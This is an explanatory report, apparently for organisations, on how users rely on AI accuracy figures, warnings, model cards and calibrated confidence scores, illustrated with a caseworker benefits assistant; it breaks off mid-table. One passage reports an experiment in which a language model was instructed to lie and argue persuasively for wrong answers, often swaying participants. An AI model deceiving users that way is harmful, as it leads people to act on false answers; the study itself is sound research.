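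An inflated claim may therefore win a provider some extra trust, but much of it will disappear if users see poor results. Honest providers can lose trust too, because 20 results are weak evidence. A score of 16 out of 20 has a 95% Wilson interval of 58% to 92%. The benefits assistant, which is 92% accurate, would score 16 or lower in about 7% of such samples. A caseworker who saw one of these low scores would be wrong to give it more weight than the provider's 500-question test, provided that the test questions resembled the ones caseworkers ask.

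Providers can also show a confidence score beside each prediction. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and showed them both a stated accuracy (60% or 90%) and confidence scores. The scores ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 for some people and from 0.8 to 1 for others. People shown the higher scores rated the predictions as more likely to be right, but did not reliably follow the model more often. Among people whose model was performing poorly, the higher scores raised that rating by 7.2 percentage points, and a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% increased switching to the model's prediction by 5.5 points.

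Halfway through, participants again saw the model's score, either 55% or 95%. From then on, this score had by far the largest effect on switching, at 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for stated accuracy and no detectable effect for confidence. Stated accuracy increased switching only if the model had also scored well. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. Each participant saw confidence levels from only one range, so the experiment is a poor test of whether people can use confidence to tell a system's good answers from its bad ones. Other researchers have tested this directly.

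### Explaining the percentage

People might ignore an accuracy figure because they don't intuitively understand what it means. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 281 people who each decided on ten loan applications. Participants made a first decision, saw the system's advice and then made a final decision. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the figure with an analogy, for example that the system was about as reliable as five-day weather forecasts, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine or French train timetables.

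Neither the figure nor the analogies had a significant effect on how often people followed the advice. Final decisions were right 54% of the time with the advice alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with the figure and an analogy. The drop with analogies was statistically significant. Participants who always followed the system would have been right in seven of the ten cases.

He and colleagues think the likely reason is that people overrated their own ability at the task. Trouble understanding the percentage does not seem to have been the obstacle, since people who were comfortable with numbers did not rely on the system more appropriately than others, and several participants said the percentage was clear enough without an analogy. In a second experiment, 248 people saw all three analogies in turn. They knew far more about weather forecasts than about French trains, but this made no difference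 to how they used the advice.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants how good they thought they were at judging loans. Overconfidence could explain why people rejected right advice, which accounted for about half of their errors, but not why they agreed with wrong advice, which accounted for the other half. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have done harm by reminding people that the system could fail, making reliance on it feel riskier than reliance on themselves. The experiment also tested only one level of accuracy, 75%, which is close to the 70% that had no visible effect in the speed-dating study.

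If people do overrate themselves, a provider should publish the users' own accuracy next to the system's. A caseworker who believes she is right 95% of the time has no reason to follow an assistant that is right 92% of the time, unless she learns that caseworkers are right 85% of the time. The speed-dating results offer some support for this. The halfway screen showed people their own score as well as the model's, and in an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found signs that people trusted the model more after learning that it had outscored them, unless it had done much worse than its stated accuracy.

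### Advice from language models

Unlike a classifier that only answers yes or no, a chatbot can give reasons and answer objections. This could help users by giving them more to check, or mislead them, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer can be convincing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to see whether people adjust to a chatbot's accuracy over several conversations.

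Participants first answered 30 hard questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered them again. The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to the adviser's answer.

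In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students had the same conversations but never learned which answers were right. The fifth question in both was one the student was unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. It also made persuasion harder by using as its fifth question the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong. The fourth compared a language model with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. The table shows how often the language model persuaded people in the fifth conversation.

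| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsure of the answer) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (unsure of the answer) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (confident and correct) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (confident and correct) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 (confident, right or wrong) | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

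People followed advisers with a good record far more than those with a bad one when they received feedback, but the record made no detectable difference when they didn't. The 48% for the consistently wrong adviser in the third experiment is higher than the 38% for the consistently right one, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

People adjusted too little even with feedback. In the first experiment, the adviser persuaded 61% of students who had just learned that it was wrong four times out of four, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance. With only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, as long as the user picks the opposite answer.

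People's opinions of the adviser were often more accurate than their behaviour. Students in the first experiment rated their likelihood of following the consistently wrong adviser in real life at 2.5 out of 7. In the second, without feedback, students noticed that the consistently right adviser made fewer mistakes than the others, but they followed all of them equally. A provider that surveys users about their trust could therefore conclude that users are suitably wary even though they still follow wrong answers.

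Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in language models starts high and falls only when they see evidence of mistakes. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the language model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers.

People have some ability to spot falsehoods without help. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, among students who got no feedback and disagreed with the adviser, it persuaded 81% when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But students who resisted a wrong answer did not distrust the adviser more on the next question, and those who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting persuasion. These findings are consistent with those on the Los Angeles caseworkers, who knew the field but could not tell good chatbots from bad ones.

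The experiments differ from ordinary use in important ways. The researchers told the language model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, whereas a normal assistant makes mistakes unintentionally and may express doubt. Participants had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing extra for being right. Jones and colleagues also varied the adviser's accuracy but gave no one a figure for it, so it is still unclear whether telling users that a chatbot failed every question in a test would protect them as well as feedback did.

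### Giving users feedback

Most workplaces don't provide the kind of feedback that the students received. If the benefits assistant wrongly says that a client can't deduct her travel costs, the caseworker may not find out until the client wins an appeal months later, and may never find out if she doesn't appeal. Clients may also lose or drop appeals for reasons unrelated to the assistant's answer, so the outcome is a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

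The office could create its own feedback by having a specialist grade 20 of the assistant's answers each week and send caseworkers the results, with corrections for any wrong answers. The results should include a running total, because a weekly score out of 20 would vary a lot by chance. After six months the total would cover about 500 answers, as many as the provider's original test, and the office could report disability questions separately.

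The best form of feedback is less clear. The students in the chatbot experiments learned the right answer each time, while participants in the speed-dating studies saw only a total after 20 predictions. Both kinds of feedback changed people's behaviour. However, He and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on risk assessment in which feedback on single decisions did little to help people judge when to rely on a system. An office that adopts a feedback scheme should check whether caseworkers start to reject more wrong answers.

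### Warnings that the system can be wrong

Many chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes, but researchers have rarely tested this notice by itself. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that organisations offer to their customers, patients or staff, and describes one direct test by Kıyak and colleagues. Medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and its standard warning did not change how they took its advice, compared with no warning.

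Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also read a warning that the adviser "may not always be correct" and were asked to think critically. In the second experiment, the consistently wrong adviser still persuaded 89% of them. The warning was clearly not enough to prevent this, but the experiment cannot show how much difference it made because everyone read it.

A much larger experiment tested warnings about flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner stayed above the chat throughout. One group saw a blank banner, and a second saw a statement that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth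 saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two stronger warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity and their interest in using it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But these warnings did not reliably make people less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends. The results are still compatible with a small benefit, a drop of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt.

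Warnings about factual errors might work better than warnings about flattery. A caseworker can look up a deduction in the rulebook, but people have a harder time checking whether they behaved badly in an argument, and they have more reason to want a particular answer. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether notices that a chatbot may make mistakes have the same weakness as warnings about flattery.

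Blanchard and colleagues divide the problem into scepticism, verification and reliance. A user has to suspect that an answer may be wrong, check it successfully and then act on the result. A general warning can at most prompt suspicion. It does not make checking quicker, so a caseworker with nine people waiting may suspect an error and still pass on the answer. Few studies measure suspicion or checking directly, so researchers often can't tell at which step a warning failed.

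A warning that did make users more sceptical of everything could reduce their accuracy. Suppose it led the caseworkers to use their own judgement instead of the benefits assistant's answers on a random fifth of questions. They would be right on 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 85%, or 90.6%, of questions, compared with 92% if they always followed the assistant. If the warning led them to use their own judgement only on disability questions, they would be right on 92.8%.

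More specific warnings therefore seem worth trying. Blanchard and colleagues report that in an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. The evidence is still limited, and none of the studies in the review compared how carefully people check risky and less risky topics within the same experiment. The benefits assistant might show a specific warning whenever a question mentions disability: "In our test, one in four answers on disability was wrong. Check the rulebook before you act."

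Organisations may also publish disclaimers to protect themselves, but that protection seems limited. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

### When an average figure helps

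An average accuracy figure applies equally to every answer, so it cannot help users decide which ones to doubt. Suppose that 400 of the benefits assistant's 500 answers each had a 99% chance of being right, and the other 100 each had a 64% chance. The assistant would still get 460 right on average, or 92%. A caseworker who could tell the two groups apart, and was right 85% of the time on both, would follow the assistant on the 400 and use her own judgement on the 100. On average she would get 481 right, or 96.2%. If every answer instead had a 92% chance of being right, the published figure would be the same, but she could do no better than to follow the assistant on all of them.

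Average accuracy is more useful for decisions that cover many answers, such as which product to buy or whether to use one at all. A city choosing between this assistant, a rival that is 80% accurate and no assistant can rank the three by average accuracy, as long as the tests used similar questions and mistakes of the same kind do similar harm.

People take error rates into account when deciding whether to use an AI tool, though perhaps not enough. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed once, three times or five times. Participants saw a summary of its results, then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

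If the tool kept failing at the same rate, the chance to use it would be worth 45 cents at a 10% failure rate and 25 cents at 50%. The value fell by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only six. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and doubts about their ability to do this well may explain some of the difference. Their bids were also about the same whether they had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams or complex ones.

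A manager can use a system's average accuracy without relying on anyone's impression of the system. If caseworkers ask the assistant 2,000 questions a week, 92% accuracy means about 160 wrong answers. The manager can then work out how many specialists the office needs to check answers, and whether that would cost more than the assistant saves.

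## Writing model cards and system cards that readers can use

Warnings about where a system fails seem more useful than general ones, and the usual place to publish them is a model card or, for a whole deployed product, a system card. But these cards usually cover how developers trained a model more than how it fails, and readers without a technical background struggle with them. There also seems to be no published experiment on whether reading a card leads people to rely on the system more appropriately.

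### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in a 2019 conference paper. They wanted developers to release each model with a short document whose standard sections include intended use, test data, results for different groups of people and ethical considerations. Google's *Model Cards* page gives example questions that a card should answer, such as when the model performs best and whether it has blind spots.

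Other researchers proposed documents for other parts of an AI product. Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested datasheets for datasets, which record how and why someone collected the data and are named after the sheets that come with electronic components. IBM researchers suggested FactSheets, modelled on the declarations in which manufacturers state that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet covers the whole system around a model (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, *Model Cards Revisited*, 2025).

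Leading AI companies now publish system cards with their most capable models. These can run to more than 100 pages, much of it on dangerous abilities, safeguards and misbehaviour in tests. A long card can still lack basic facts. The Stanford researchers, for example, could not find the number of test items in GPT-6 Astra's card.

The benefits office needs a system card for its assistant. The provider may well have built the assistant on another company's general-purpose model, and that company's model card would not cover the city's eligibility rules, the software that searches them or the questions caseworkers ask.

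### A card for the benefits assistant

The middle column below is a short card for the assistant. The right-hand column fills the same fields with entries that would help no one.

| Field | Entry in the card | Empty entry |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Benefits assistant 3.1, with the October 2026 rulebook. We wrote this card in November 2026. | "Latest version" |
| Intended use | Helping trained caseworkers answer single questions, in English, about eligibility for city benefits. The caseworker makes the decision. | "Supports benefits work" |
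| Uses to avoid | Do not act on an answer about disability without checking the rulebook. Do not let the assistant decide a whole case. Do not give clients direct access. | "Use responsibly" |
| Test data | 500 questions that we drew at random from a year of emails to the policy helpdesk. The developers had not seen them. | "Evaluated on a large internal dataset" |
| Results by group | Disability: 30 of 40 right (75%). All others: 430 of 460 (93.5%). Overall: 460 of 500 (92%). Caseworkers alone: 85% on both kinds. | "92% accurate" |
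| Known failures | Six of the ten wrong answers on disability overlooked a deduction that the rules allow, such as travel to hospital appointments. | "May sometimes make mistakes" |
| Upkeep and contact | We grade 100 live answers a month and retest after any change to the model or the rules. Report errors to the address on the help page. | "We are committed to continuous improvement" |

The version number shows readers whether the card describes the system they are using. Even this can be unclear, because developers often build models on top of other models. For a study of how people read cards, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022, *Interactive Model Cards*) chose a model that was technically three: a general language model, a smaller copy of it, and a version of that copy tuned to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Each had its own limits, and the card format included no guidance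 on how much to say about the first two.

The intended use should name a user and a task. A trained caseworker may notice that an answer ignores household size, while a client probably won't. Uses to avoid need to be just as specific, so that a caseworker can recognise one when it comes up. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Of the sections on uses, 58% described what the model was built to do, but only 8% covered misuse or unsuitable uses. Some sections on limitations had disclaimers such as "not intended for production", which may protect the developer but don't help someone choosing between two tasks.

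Readers need to know where the test questions came from and whether the system could have seen them during training, because if it did, a high score may partly reflect memorized answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Results by group should include the number of cases as well as the percentage. One expert interviewed by Crisan and colleagues first thought a model did well on a particular group, but changed their mind after seeing how few examples there were. The assistant's card gives "30 of 40" for this reason. Liang and colleagues observed that most cards with results gave only totals for a whole test set.

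Disclosing a known failure is useful if the reader can act on it. Some Hugging Face cards include a warning that a summarising model may ignore anything after the first 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), so a user with a longer document knows to split it. By contrast, one expert in the study by Crisan and colleagues called standard ethics statements a "cop-out" because they amount to "there is some bias somewhere".

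Developers seem most likely to omit maintenance plans from their cards. Puhlfürß and colleagues compared ten published cards with requirements from 26 AI ethics guidelines, three documentation formats and three earlier studies. All ten cards had information on the quality of the data, training or results. None described how the developers would keep the model accurate after release, and of the three formats, only IBM's FactSheets included this requirement.

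### How complete published cards are

When Liang and colleagues collected their data in October 2022, 43% of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face had a model card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, but many of the cards lacked the sections that matter most to someone deciding whether to rely on a model.

| Section | Share of all cards that had it | Share of the 100 most downloaded |
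|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Sections that were present could still be thin. The researchers' software, which sorted sentences by topic, found test results in only 27% of the evaluation sections, which would be about 4% of all cards. The software probably missed some results, and developers may have put others elsewhere. The share of cards with a limitations section fell over time.

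*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a later and much smaller check, examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% and descriptions of unsuitable uses in roughly 60%. These results are better than the 2022 figures, but the difference may reflect how the cards were chosen and scored more than any real improvement.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large study, covers 66,909 Hugging Face models. It compares the most popular 10% with the least popular 80%. Popular models had longer cards, more code examples and more links to research papers. The researchers read a sample of 18 popular cards themselves, and 12 had content on limits or intended use. The sample is small, and the 95% Wilson interval for that share runs from 44% to 84%, but a substantial minority of popular models' cards may have neither.

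Popularity might lead developers to write better cards, or better cards might attract users. Liang and colleagues tested the second possibility by writing cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. A Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the paper spent about 40 minutes and roughly 600 words on each. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. Subtracting the change in the second group from the change in the first removes any trend that affected both.

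The results were mixed. Downloads of the 16 models in one batch rose by 29%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 48%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the other batch rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% in its comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the larger batch. This is not very convincing, because they uploaded the two batches only a week apart, the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads, and any holiday effect should have appeared in the comparison group too. More downloads would show that cards attract users, but a card that honestly describes a weakness might be useful because it deters some of them.

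Large companies are not consistently more open than hobbyists. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, from data sources to the effects of their products. In the 2025 edition, the average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

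Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that 2025 was the first year the researchers updated the original indicators. They also had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

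The index shows which facts buyers will have trouble getting. Companies usually published results on their models' abilities and risks, but often gave too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. A high score on the index is not evidence that a model is accurate, since a company could disclose everything about an inaccurate one.

### What readers make of cards

Crisan and colleagues interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics, then 20 analysts who used AI models at work but had no formal training in the field. All ten experts doubted that a non-expert would understand a standard card or know how to act on it. They also found the text hard to skim. Several pointed to terms such as "precision" and "recall", and one said even their students needed a cheat sheet.

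The researchers then built an interactive card. It had a short summary in plain words, with technical details that readers could open. Readers could type in their own sentences to see how the model classified them, and look at its accuracy for groups defined by race, gender or veteran status. A warning appeared when a group had too few examples. Of the 20 analysts, 18 found this card easier to read and understand than the standard one, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four complained that it contained too much information.

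The comparison somewhat favoured the interactive card, because every analyst saw the standard card first, without help, and then got a demonstration of the interactive one. The analysts also gave their opinions in paid interviews, which may not match what they would do at work. One expert remarked that some people read all the documentation at the start and others look at it only when they hit a problem. A caseworker with nine people waiting is likely to look at the card only when she hits a problem, and may not open it at all.

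In 2023, Bracamonte and colleagues showed non-experts long and short versions of model cards. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports that people found the long versions less understandable, but that the short ones made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. A provider that wants to look trustworthy may therefore be tempted to write more than its readers can absorb.

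Bogucka and colleagues asked 235 people to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. The participants were AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public chosen to resemble the US population. Some had a full impact assessment report, and others had a card that described the system's purpose, benefits, risks and safeguards in plain terms. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This is the best evidence that a short document can improve a decision about whether to adopt a system. It doesn't show whether people who read a card will later catch the system's wrong answers.

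Some researchers have tried to condense a card into a label like the ones on fridges and washing machines. For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues interviewed 16 people about prototype labels for models that recognise images. Each label had a letter grade, four measurements and colour-coded icons. Interviewees liked how quickly they could read the labels and thought the labels would help managers and customers. But several misunderstood the measurements. One took "robustness", which meant accuracy on altered images, as a sign that the model seldom hallucinated. Some noticed the colours only when they saw a second label.

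The grades could mislead a buyer who cared mostly about accuracy. One model identified 63% of images correctly and got an A, while another identified 81% and got a C. The grade combined accuracy with robustness, speed and energy use, and the more accurate model took nearly twice as long and used nearly three times as much energy. Both grades are reasonable for someone who wants an efficient model, but a hospital or a benefits office would probably choose the more accurate one.

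Labels also influenced what people thought about. Hardly anyone mentioned energy use when describing what they needed from AI, but it became a main topic once they saw it on the label. If the benefits assistant had a label showing its accuracy on disability questions, caseworkers might start to think about that too. The interviews can't establish this, because there were only 16, five of them with former colleagues of the researchers, and nearly all the interviewees had practical experience with AI.

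None of these studies measured reliance. That would require giving a card to some users and not to others, then counting how often each group followed right answers and rejected wrong ones. The experiments on stated accuracy suggest that a percentage in a card will have some effect at first and less once users see results for themselves. Cabrera and colleagues found that descriptions of typical failures helped people, which is more hopeful because a good card would contain similar descriptions. But their participants saw the descriptions as part of the task, while caseworkers would have to look for the card.

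### Legal duties to publish documentation

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the models, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice includes a standard form on which providers can record the information, and encourages them to consider publishing that information.

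The city in the example would therefore depend on the assistant's provider to pass on what it had learned from the model's developer. The Act's list of minimum information for such companies includes the model's intended tasks, its release date and its acceptable uses, but no error rate. The separate rules for high-risk systems would cover the assistant's own accuracy, once they apply.

Even so, buyers can use the code as a checklist. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, turns the code's requirements into a table and checks each model's documentation against it. It argues that poor documentation shifts the work of assessing risk from the provider to the public body that adopts the model. Companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher on the Transparency Index than those that had not. The code may not be the cause, since companies that were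 already more open may have been more willing to sign.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train very large models, using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish its intended uses, any restrictions on use, the languages it supports and a way to contact them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. A system card or model card with this information satisfies the law. The law is about severe dangers, and a developer could comply without publishing how often its model gives wrong answers.

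A US rule on health software came closer to what users need. From January 2025, makers of certified health-record software had to show hospital staff 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, including its intended use, uses to avoid, performance measures and details of any outside validation. A hospital using a sepsis model like Epic's could have looked up whether anyone had tested it on other hospitals' patients. In December 2025, the federal office responsible for the rule proposed removing these requirements, which it described as model cards, as part of a wider deregulation effort. Hospitals should check whether the requirements still apply before relying on them, or write the attributes they need into their contracts.

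### Self-reported and written for experts

Critics object that providers write their own cards and write them for other experts. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024) argue that cards use language policymakers can't follow and omit safety details that matter to the public. Crisan and colleagues note that the usual format depends on the developer to report accurately. To check a claim, they add, a reader has to run their own analysis, and most caseworkers could not do that.

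A fixed template would make omissions easier to see, because a field for known failures would stand out if left blank. It would also let a buyer compare two products line by line. The Coalition for Health AI, a US industry group, drafted a template for medical tools, the *Applied Model Card Template* (2024). But templates do not ensure that anyone fills them in properly. Hugging Face had guidelines for cards when Liang and colleagues did their study, and five out of six cards had no section on limitations.

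Providers can help non-experts by putting a few plain sentences at the top of the card and the technical details underneath. The studies by Crisan and by Bogucka support this approach, at least for reading and for one-off decisions. But the provider still chooses what goes at the top. The benefits assistant's summary might be "Right on 92% of questions", which would look good but leave out what caseworkers most need to know. A better summary would be "Right on 92% of questions overall, but only 75% of those about disability. Check the rulebook for these."

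Caseworkers who never open the card could still see that sentence if the card were machine-readable. If the provider stores each entry in a standard format, the city's software can display the disability warning beside an answer about disability. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health records, has drafted such a format in *StructureDefinition ModelCard* (2025), though the draft is at the lowest maturity level.

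Software can also fill in some fields. About 85% of the environmental impact sections in the 2022 data came from model-building tools that estimated emissions automatically. Language models can draft the rest of a card from a research paper, but *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a trade-off between filling in more fields and sticking to the facts. Its measure of completeness is the share of expected fields that contain anything, so a made-up entry counts as much as a true one. Most studies of published cards have a similar weakness, since they record whether a section exists and not whether it is correct. Drafting tools also can't supply results for tests the provider never ran, such as a separate test of disability questions.

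None of these remedies corrects a false entry. To check the figures, buyers can ask for the graded test answers behind them or run a small test of their own, and a third party can do the same for many buyers. Regulators who pursue false claims about accuracy in advertisements could probably also act on false claims in a card.

Readers can trust some entries in a card more than others. A provider gains nothing by inventing a weakness, so the admission that a quarter of disability answers were wrong is fairly credible, although the true figure could be worse. A card that lists no known failures is harder to interpret, because the provider may have a very good system or may not have looked for failures. A buyer should ask how the provider looked for them.

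## Reporting how confident the system is in each answer

Caseworkers can learn from a model card that a quarter of the assistant's disability answers were wrong, but not which ones. Reporting a confidence level with each answer, such as "90% sure", can help them judge which answers to doubt. To be useful, these levels have to be calibrated, meaning that answers marked 90% are right about 90% of the time. They also have to be generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Language models are often overconfident when asked to give their confidence as a number, but a provider can correct much of the error using a few hundred graded answers.

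### Where the confidence figure comes from

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The simplest confidence report combines the probabilities of the tokens it chose. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use a formula that averages the logarithms, so that long answers don't automatically score lower than short ones:

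confidence = exp((1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give a confidence of 0.88. The calculation takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the probabilities, but many companies don't let customers see them. The score also depends on wording as well as content. The assistant might put nearly all its probability on answers that mean "no" but split it between "No, she can't" and "Travel is not deductible", which would lower the score.

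A provider can also ask the model to state how confident it is, on a scale from 0 to 100. This works with any model and adds only a few words to the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the reply is just more text, because training teaches a model to imitate the way people talk about being sure, but not how accurate such statements tend to be. This explains why stated figures can be badly off, but they can still be useful. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Tian and colleagues showing that stated confidence could be a better guide than token probabilities for models tuned to follow instructions.

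A method that takes more computing is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers mean "no" and two mean "yes", the confidence in "no" is 80%. A variant called semantic entropy adds up −p log p over the different meanings, where p is the share of answers with each meaning. It is 0 when all ten agree and 0.50 for a split of eight to two. Ten samples take about ten times as much computing as one, and the provider needs a way to decide which answers mean the same thing. Sampling also misses errors that the model makes every time. If the benefits assistant gave the same wrong answer every time to each of 40 questions, its confidence would be 100% on all 40.

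The remaining method is to train a separate predictor, often called a probe, that estimates the chance that an answer is right from the model's internal values as it produces the answer. Training a probe requires graded answers and access to the model's internals, so a provider that builds on another company's closed model can't use this method.

| Source of the figure | What the provider needs | Extra cost per answer | Main weakness |
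|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities | Almost none | Depends on wording as well as content |
| Stated number | Any model | A few words | Often too high |
| Agreement among samples | Any model, and a way to group answers by meaning | Nine more answers, for ten samples | Misses errors the model repeats |
| Separate predictor | Access to the model's internals, and graded answers for training | Almost none | Needs retraining when the model changes |

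*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared these sources on trivia questions, using Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Each source was scored by AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. Stated confidence scored 0.55, barely better than guessing. The model gave a figure at or near the maximum on 98% of questions but was right on only 57%. A measure based on the probabilities of the first token scored 0.70, and probes scored between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on where in the network they were applied.

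Repeated sampling scored 0.999, but this is a misleading guide to practice because Cacioli counted how many of the ten samples were right, which requires an answer key. Once a system is in use, a provider can count only how many samples agree with each other. The ranking of the other methods may also differ for larger models, whose stated confidence tends to be more informative.

### Measuring calibration

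Suppose the benefits assistant reports a confidence with each of its 500 test answers. It reports 98% for 400 of them, and 380 of those (95%) are right. It reports 90% for the other 100, and 80 of those are right. It is therefore overconfident by 3 percentage points on the larger group and 10 on the smaller one. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, since the reported confidence falls outside the 95% Wilson interval for each group's accuracy (92.4% to 96.7% for the larger group and 71.1% to 86.7% for the smaller).

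Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |average confidence in group b − share right in group b|

For the assistant, this is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.044. Its confidence is off by 4.4 points on average.

Most systems report more than two levels of confidence, so researchers sort the answers into bins, such as 80% to 90% and 90% to 100%. The ECE depends on the choice of bins, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*. Suppose the assistant had reported 91% for the 400 answers and 96% for the 100. With a single bin from 90% to 100%, the average confidence would be 92%, the same as the share of answers that were right, and the ECE would be zero. With separate bins, it would be 0.064. Very small bins can make the ECE too high, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence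 and accuracy, and a bin of ten answers reported at 92% can't be exactly 92% right.

The Brier score avoids bins by scoring each answer separately:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the reported confidence and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. An answer reported at 98% confidence scores 0.0004 if it is right and 0.96 if it is wrong. The assistant's average score over all 500 answers is 0.0727.

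A system gets its best expected Brier score by reporting its actual confidence. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while reporting 90% gives 0.17, which is worse. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Confidence reports can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If the assistant reported 92% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be zero, because 92% of its answers are right. But caseworkers would learn nothing that wasn't already in the provider's performance statement. The reports would lack discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and their AUC would be 0.5.

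The table compares four possible reports on the same 500 answers. The last column assumes that caseworkers follow the assistant when its reported confidence is above their own 85% accuracy, and otherwise use their own judgement.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUC | Right out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% for every answer | 0 | 0.0736 | 0.50 | 460 |
| 98% for 400 answers, 90% for 100 | 0.044 | 0.0727 | 0.66 | 460 |
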